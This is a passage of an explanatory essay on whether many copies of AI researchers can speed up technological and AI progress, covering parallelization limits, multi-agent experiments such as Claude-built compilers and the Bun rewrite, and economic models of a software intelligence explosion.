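A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second identical research team may only repeat the first team's discovery, which adds almost nothing because anyone can already use it. Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell argues that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can split research into different tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

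The usual allowance for repeated work is the duplication parameter λ in the Jones equation. If the number of researchers rises by some factor, the pace of discovery rises by that factor to the power λ:

| λ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 | 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 8 | 63 |

At λ = 0.3, a thousand copies of a good researcher would speed up a field about as much as eight researchers who never repeated one another's work.

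### A ceiling on useful researchers

In the Jones equation, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed, however low λ is. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. Yet if one team could do it in ten years, the equation implies that at λ = 0.5, 276 billion teams could do it in ten minutes, about 526,000 times as fast.

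Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", which is anything that helps researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

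Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 AI researchers, and their number grows tenfold a year. Its tools can coordinate 20,000 of them, and better tools raise that limit by 50 percent a year:

| Year | AI researchers | Number the tools can coordinate | Useful researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 67,500 | 67,500 |
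| 4 | 10,000,000 | 101,250 | 101,250 |

Useful effort at first grows as fast as the number of copies, but after the second year it grows by only 50 percent a year. With the ratio λ/β at 0.375, productivity growth would eventually settle at about 16 percent a year, which is very fast but not explosive.

Trammell distinguishes three cases for a field in which AI does all the research and better technology leads to more AI researchers:

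- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort. The ceiling never matters, and growth accelerates as in the standard models.
- It improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort. Growth still explodes, but later.
- It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

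He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, we can learn little from past growth rates about how fast technology can advance, because research rarely reached that limit.

Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. Experiments contain steps that must happen in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make any of them shorter. Researchers must also avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across promising directions. A laboratory could not avoid these problems by trying everything at once, because even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, far too many to store.

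He still expects automation to speed up research greatly, but he does not claim to know which case applies. To find out, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers could see at what point extra agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way, and how much that point shifts with better coordination software.

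### Why copies may work together better than people

Human teams become harder to run as they grow. The software engineer Fred Brooks described the problem in 1975, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarises Brooks's law as saying that communication overhead rises with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950.

Copies of a model avoid some of the difficulties people have in working together. Trammell points out that they can start with the same weights and background information, without years of education, and can share code and experiment records. He expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together when AI researchers replace human ones. Copies may also trust one another more, as Hanson expected of ems, and an AI model will presumably not leave its laboratory to start a competitor.

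Shared records still take time to read. Suppose each agent posts ten notes an hour of 200 tokens each, and every agent reads all of them. In a team of ten, each agent reads 20,000 tokens an hour. In a team of 100, each reads 200,000, and the whole team reads 20 million, 100 times as much as the smaller team. Copies can read much faster than people, but the total amount of reading still grows with the square of the team's size unless each agent reads only part of the record.

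### Shared errors

Copies are easy to coordinate because they have the same training, but this also gives them the same blind spots. Trammell calls this a severe limitation of today's models. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters when copies pool their judgement, for example by averaging their estimates of how promising an experiment is. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, n copies are worth

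n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges:

| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 5.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, no number of copies is equivalent to more than five independent judges. These correlations are only illustrations. The formula does not apply to work that a reliable test can check, since one correct proof is enough however many copies fail to find it.

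*Athanor* (2026) shows how similar AI researchers' choices can be. Four agents spent 104 hours turning a raw language model into a useful assistant, for about $12,000. On the tests they worked with, their best version scored 67.3 and the developer's own assistant scored 66.5. On tests held back until the end, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9. The agents built on one another's progress, but they mostly recombined known methods and settled early on one recipe. They also checked the format of their training data but rarely whether it was correct, and a fifth agent of the same kind would probably have neglected that check too.

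Low diversity may be temporary. Trammell argues that developers can change artificial networks far more easily than anyone can change a brain, so teams of AI researchers could eventually think more differently from one another than human teams do.

### Dividing a fixed amount of thinking

Whether a team of agents beats a single agent depends strongly on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget:

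| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3 percent.

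Financial analysis gained from using several agents because it splits into parts. One agent can read the news, another can search company filings and a third can study the effects on a firm's operations, while a coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent can build a wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The agents used up much of the thinking the task needed on messages to each other.

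Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of reasoning turns a team needs rises with team size to the power of about 1.7, so doubling the number of agents more than triples the turns. With a fixed budget, this leaves each agent little room to reason once a team has more than three or four agents. In separate tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar number in application development, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though this result does not show which team size produced the best software.

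Kim and colleagues also tried mixing models within a team, which should have reduced shared errors, but it helped very little. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up of the stronger model alone, while those without a coordinator gained two points, mostly because of their stronger member.

Every team had the same budget as a single agent, so the experiment shows when it helps to divide a fixed amount of thinking among agents, but not how much a company gains by paying for more copies. The models are also from 2025, and teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. As models improve, teams may become useful mainly for harder tasks.

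### Software projects that divide into separate tasks

Two large programming projects had far bigger budgets. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. He reports that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code.

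The agents had no manager and no way to message one another. Before starting a task, an agent saved a file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored the code made the second one choose something else. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could fix a different one.

Sixteen agents working in parallel stopped being more useful than one when they tried to compile Linux, the core of a widely used operating system. This was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes.

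Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established compiler that he knew to be correct. A new test compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault lay in the files that the agents' compiler had handled, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files. The test was parallelization technology in Trammell's sense. It made the extra agents useful again with the same model and number of copies, though a person had to invent it.

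The copies also had to learn the job, because each session started with no knowledge of the project. Carlini writes that agents spent significant time finding their way around, and he had them keep detailed notes for later sessions. The agents often rewrote code that already existed, so he assigned one of them to merge the duplicates. Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review in which Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, calls this one "a competent textbook implementation". The agents had divided up a large amount of work that programmers already knew how to do.

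In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used many more copies of Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the project had more than half a million lines of code in 1,448 files. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with about 64 copies working at the peak. By the time he merged the new code, the work had cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's prices.

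The agents got in one another's way at first. About two minutes after Sumner started them on all the files, one agent set aside unfinished changes, another brought them back and a third deleted everything that had not been saved. He banned the commands that caused this and split the agents across four separate copies of the code. Later, the new program had about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling. He had the software list them once, grouped by section, and the 64 agents worked through the list.

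Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers a year, which is about 6,000 hours of work. Sixty-four agents running without a break for 11 days would work almost 17,000 hours, so the agents may have needed up to three hours for each hour of an engineer's time. The true figure is lower, because 64 was the peak number and the machine stalled at times. On these figures, the project finished about 33 times sooner because many copies could work at once, day and night, so each copy did not need to be faster than a person over the whole job.

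Few projects can be divided up this well. The old program already showed what every file should do, and a test suite with over a million checks showed whether the new program did it. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. Sumner gave the reviewers only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, because a copy that had written something tended to defend it. So giving identical copies different instructions can make them useful critics of one another.

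Even so, 19 known errors got through. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one kind of check in Zig always runs the code inside it, but the Rust counterpart is left out of the finished program, along with the code inside it. Agents trained in the same way could easily miss the same difference, although Bun's tests did not catch these errors either.

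### From one agent to a hundred on research problems

The closest test so far to Trammell's proposal is *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026). Up to 100 agents had 12 hours to work on each of 12 problems, including speeding up programs for graphics chips, formalising a mathematical proof and finding ways to exploit a browser. An automatic scorer rated every attempt. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model.

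The researchers compared three ways of using the agents. The agents could all work alone, with only the best result counting. They could also form one large team that shared notes on a forum, or several small teams that had no contact with one another.

Agents who worked alone soon stopped adding much. Fifty of them achieved 81 to 100 percent of the gain that 100 achieved. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is roughly

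μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. On a problem about classifying the points of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams of ten averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The exact version of the formula gives these expected best scores:

| Agents | All working alone | In teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | |
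| 10 | 70 | 79 |
| 100 | 82 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 90 | At or near the maximum of 100 |

Ten agents working alone scored 69.1, close to the formula's figure. Each tenfold increase in their number adds fewer points than the one before, first 18, then 11, then 9. With a constant λ below 1, each tenfold increase would multiply progress by the same factor, so a λ estimated from a few agents could greatly overstate what a million isolated copies would achieve. However, the scale stops at 100, which may make late progress look smaller than it is.

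Averaged over the 12 problems, a team of ten agents that shared notes scored 10 percent higher than the best of ten separate agents. With 100 agents, ten such teams scored 27 percent higher than the best of 100 separate agents. The largest gain was on the mathematical proof, where the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

Wang and colleagues tested single teams of up to 100 agents on four problems, and the team of 100 scored lower than the team of 64 on all of them. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. On two of the problems, even 100 agents that never communicated produced a better best result than the team of 100. This is likely because large groups of people or models tend to settle on one solution too soon, as earlier studies found. Splitting the agents into separate teams preserves some variety at no extra cost.

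Teams with a manager who assigned the work also did worse than teams without one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, a coordinator produced the best results in financial analysis. A manager may help when everyone knows in advance how to divide a job, but get in the way when the hard part is finding the right approach.

Many weak copies can sometimes replace a few strong ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, teams of the small model beat the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight problems at equal cost. On the mathematical proof, eight teams of ten agents scored 52.0, against 47.9 for five agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. But teamwork helped less when a problem was easy for a stronger model, as in Kim and colleagues' tests.

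Results on these research problems are unusually easy to score. A laboratory that doesn't know which of ten results is right can't pick the best one, so it may gain less from extra teams than these scores suggest. But the method also discards the work of nine teams out of ten. Real researchers can often combine several discoveries, so extra teams may add more to progress than the scores suggest.

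Other experiments show that running more trials is easier than turning them into progress. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta that enters machine-learning competitions. With eight agents on eight processors, the system ran about eight times as many experiments as with one agent on one processor. On average, its entries beat 81.5 percent of human competitors' entries after 24 hours and 83.1 percent after 72 hours. Tripling the computing therefore added only 1.6 percentage points, although gains are harder to make near the top of a ranking.

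In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent taught new skills to its own physical robot. The paper reports that the agents copied and merged one another's successful methods, and that adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a working method. Copying the agents alone would not have produced this result, because each new agent also came with a robot to experiment on.

### Estimating λ for AI agents

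None of these studies estimates λ, but one of Wang and colleagues' problems allows a rough calculation. The agents had to speed up a program for graphics chips. Single agents made it 3.58 times as fast on average, and teams of ten made it 6.74 times as fast. If A is the program's speed relative to where it started, solving the Jones equation over a period t gives

A^β − 1 proportional to R^λ × t

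With ten times as many researchers and the same amount of time, the two speeds imply a different λ for each value of β:

| Idea difficulty (β) | Implied λ | Ratio λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.28 |

The same result could mean that agents mostly repeat one another's work (a low λ), or that they repeat little of it but further speed-ups are hard to find (a high β). Trammell warns that experiments must be designed to separate the two. The ratio of λ to β varies much less, as it does in the American data, and is close to the 0.32 to 0.38 estimated there. But one program and one team size are far too little evidence to treat the match as more than a coincidence.

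Comparing extra agents with extra time would help separate λ from β. In the equation above, ten agents make as much progress as one agent working 10^λ times as long, whatever the value of β. If ten agents achieve in a day what one achieves in five days, λ is 0.7.

Wang and colleagues made one such comparison, on the network problem. Doubling an agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a second agent for the same six hours raised the score by 5.4 points. This would put λ above 1, meaning that two agents get more done than one agent with twice the time, but probably only because a single agent had almost stopped making progress after six hours and a partner with a different approach helped it continue. Human researchers can keep learning about a problem for years. Until AI agents can do something similar, a λ measured this way will partly reflect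 how soon they get stuck.

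## Whether copied researchers can speed up AI research without more chips

Copied workers could have their largest effect in AI research. A developer that makes its AI software more efficient can run more copies of its AI researchers on the chips it already owns, and those copies can improve the software again. If this loop is strong enough, AI progress keeps accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. It is the strongest test of the copying argument because all the acceleration must come from copies and better software, without new chips or factories.

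*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Cunningham et al., 2026) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off. The paper argues that this need not follow, since improvements may get harder to find or research may run short of something else it needs.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, once AI matches experts at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. At the current pace of efficiency gains, this automated workforce would then grow a hundredfold within months or years. The American research workforce took seven decades to grow that much.

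### When each doubling comes faster than the last

The usual condition for an explosion comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They suppose that AI can already do every part of AI research. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easy ideas have gone. What happens then depends on how many more:

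| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up only if the increase is less than a factor of two. Progress slows down with the steeper increase, while with the gentler one it speeds up so much that efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

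Forethought measures the returns to software research with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. New abilities count as a doubling if they raise the AI's output as much as doubling its efficiency would. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so an explosion requires r to be above 1.

The same condition follows from the Jones equation. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, and r corresponds to the ratio λ/β. For the American economy that ratio is only about 0.375. If the first doubling takes one month, different values of r give these results:

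| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 (American economy) | 3.2 | about 4,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

Progress can be fast without an explosion. At r = 0.7, software would become 32 times as efficient in the first ten months before progress slowed.

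### How much harder the next idea is to find

Diminishing returns are one of the main objections to an intelligence explosion that the philosopher David Thorstad raises in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that as a field uses up its easy ideas, each further improvement takes more research, so the feedback loop of AI improving AI should weaken.

Forethought's condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find, since every doubling in the example needs more papers than the last. Computer chips show that returns can be high even when the effort required rises steeply. Chip makers have needed ever more researchers to keep improving chips on schedule, yet Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Forethought warns that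 these figures may be somewhat too high. Even so, Thorstad's premise can be true without preventing an explosion. Whether one happens depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the workforce grows.

Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. Most of the estimates that Forethought collected come from Epoch AI:

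| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, but its 90 percent range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

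These estimates leave out gains from better prompting, extra training after the main run and new abilities. Including those gains brings Forethought's best guess to between 1 and 4. Forethought then halves the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year. Some of their discoveries may have been easy ones that became possible only when machines reached a new size, and no more of these would appear with a fixed stock of chips. The halving is a judgement, and it moves the range from almost entirely above the threshold to both sides of it.

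Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently confirm their argument.

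Whatever r is now, it must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to be just above human ability. It points out that the first fully automated researchers will probably need far more computation to train than a person's brain uses while they grow up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

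Training a leading model may also take three months or more, and the model cannot start work until training ends. A developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Forethought therefore expects long training runs to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far such workarounds can go.

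### Experiments need the same chips

Researchers need computing power, called experimental compute, to test new AI methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the final training of released models took 10 percent. If the number of chips is fixed, running more copied researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments.

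Suppose a laboratory's staff think of 1,000 experiments a month worth running, but its chips can run only 200. The laboratory moves a quarter of the chips to running AI researchers, who propose 3,000 more experiments a month. It now has 4,000 ideas and can test only 150. If the new ideas are no better than the old ones, and nobody can tell which are best, progress falls by a quarter. The AI researchers make up for the chips they use only if they make the average experiment at least a third more valuable.

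Forethought suggests that abundant AI labour could make better use of existing chips by removing bugs before an experiment starts, choosing the most promising experiments, stopping each one as soon as the answer is clear and analysing the results more thoroughly. Some improvements, such as better prompting, need few chips to test. Whether this is enough to speed up research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many researchers there are.

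Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They asked how the companies' mix of computing and staff changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They obtained two answers:

| What researchers need besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Standard error |
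|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments close to the size of the leading models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The first estimate implies that labour can easily replace compute, while the second implies that it can hardly replace experiments at all. The second elasticity is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

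The two estimates differ because leading models have grown so much. If the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need a thousand times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs a hundred times more. Over the decade, AI companies put a growing share of their research spending into computing. This looks like a switch from people to machines if they were buying computing power as it got cheaper, but if they were buying experiments whose price kept rising, it looks as though they could not do without those experiments.

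Neither estimate is reliable, because both rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies, and the staff figures do not separate researchers from salespeople. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, which fixes the number of full-scale experiments. If the true ratio changed a lot over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

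The conditions for an explosion in their model show how much depends on the answer:

| Elasticity between labour and compute | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ/β above 1 divided by labour's share of research |
| Below 1 | Ideas that become easier to find (β below 0) |

If the elasticity is exactly 1 and compute makes up two thirds of research, an explosion would require λ/β to exceed 3, which is well above most estimates for software. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Copies make no difference to that condition, because a fixed human staff would also produce an explosion if it held.

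Better algorithms could let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought argues that if these algorithms let a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But the same algorithms would make the leading models more capable. If new methods have to work on those models, and the models still take as many chips to train, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

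Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A laboratory that could always do this could run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute, but this would be a one-time gain. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant advantage of this kind does not change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, first from a thousandth of full scale, then from a millionth, and so on.

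### More researchers and more tasks

Forethought's condition applies once AI can do all research tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether an intelligence explosion could begin while people still do some of those tasks. He objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

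In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, and progress has to come from two directions:

- Efficiency is the amount of work that each unit of inference compute does on tasks AI can already perform. A gain in efficiency acts like population growth for AI researchers.
- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.

If AI can do half the tasks in a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, even unlimited AI labour raises research capacity to at most that of 5,900 people. This calculation uses the same formula that Erdil and Besiroglu apply to a whole economy. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks but the chips can supply only 1,000 researchers' worth of work, capacity cannot exceed that of 2,000 people, because the copies have to cover more tasks. Research capacity is eventually limited by whichever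 grows more slowly, the share of tasks AI can do or the amount of work the chips can supply.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each, and both must be above 1. The work that AI does per unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. He divides 1.33 by 1.24 to get a return of 1.07 for efficiency.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. He also estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. Together these estimates give a return of 3.45. The 60 percent figure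 comes from only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, and those tasks have clearer goals than most research.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline return | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Median in the simulations | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| 95% interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Simulations with a return above 1 | 56% | 85% |

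Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of simulations, so these ended in an explosion. In another 37 percent, only the efficiency return was too low. Tadepalli says the 49 percent figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency has the lower return, as it did in 80 percent of simulations.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Estimates of this rate vary widely. The price of running open models at a fixed level of performance fell about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. Used alone, this figure implies a return of about 1.4. But Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model and found that most algorithmic progress since 2012 works only at large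 scale. Of the 6,930-fold gain in efficiency up to 2023, only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale, which implies a return of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt the lowest figure. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger models every year. If their computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that work better at a fixed size. Nobody knows how many such methods there are.

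Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute. He calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and says his paper explains how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, not every role that compute would play. If experimental compute were counted as a research input, total inputs would have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and his estimate of the efficiency return would drop from 1.07 to 0.8. In the other direction, the model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with much better research judgement than any person, and it assumes that humans always keep at least one task.

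### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research already produces self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year;
- the increase in research effort from a slightly more capable model;
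- the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms, which they put at 6.5.

The third number uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The product exceeds 1 if one extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15 percent more productive.

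They estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required a total gain of more than ninefold.

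The 9 percent figure is probably too high as a measure of research effort, because people often overestimate how much a tool helps them and research also depends on experiments. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent a point. The fourfold figure also comes from the report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. However, an average over 16 points would not show any recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, because early models hardly helped with research.

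The threshold is uncertain too. A return to research of 1.9, the top of the range Chan and colleagues use, would lower it to about 8 percent, just below the estimated gain, while a return of 0.8 would put it at 19 percent. The calculation suggests that AI research had not become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but the gap between the estimated gain and the threshold is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

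An acceleration might also affect only part of AI development, and the slower parts would then limit overall progress. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's arithmetic capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress in areas where results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but these spurts may not make AI much better at other work.

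### What developers report

AI companies have published several measures of how far they have automated their own research. The table also includes METR's survey, the only one of these figures from outside the companies:

| Who measured it | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | From about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August |
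| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | Up about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often the model chose a better next research step than human researchers | From 50% for 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 |
| Anthropic's staff | Their own productivity with Claude | About 4 times as high |
| Technical workers surveyed by METR | Their own productivity with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high |
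| OpenAI | Share of research compute that runs AI coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 |

The 26 percent figure covers the widest range of work. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated it by sorting its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it takes and rating how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks AI took over.

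The share of tasks AI does differs from the increase in speed it produces. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly, and people spent the time saved on the other 74 percent, they would get through about 35 percent more work. The gain could be larger if AI also did useful work that nobody had time for before. It would be smaller if staff had to spend a lot of time checking results or had to wait for experiments.

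None of these measures shows how fast AI itself is improving. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that progress over the last few years had been "rapid but largely steady". They noted that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, taken from OpenAI's own research, that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

OpenAI's figure is most relevant to the competition for chips. The company evidently finds it worthwhile to give coding agents a fast-growing share of its research compute. But it did not say how large that share is, and a 100-fold increase from a tiny base could still leave nearly all the chips for experiments.

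A METR experiment suggests that the returns to more agent time can fall quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, which is the kind of test that Trammell proposes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and the returns to it fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run. If they hold more widely, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would soon gain more from using its next processor-hour for an experiment than for another copy.

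## Physical capital, experiments and institutions as limits

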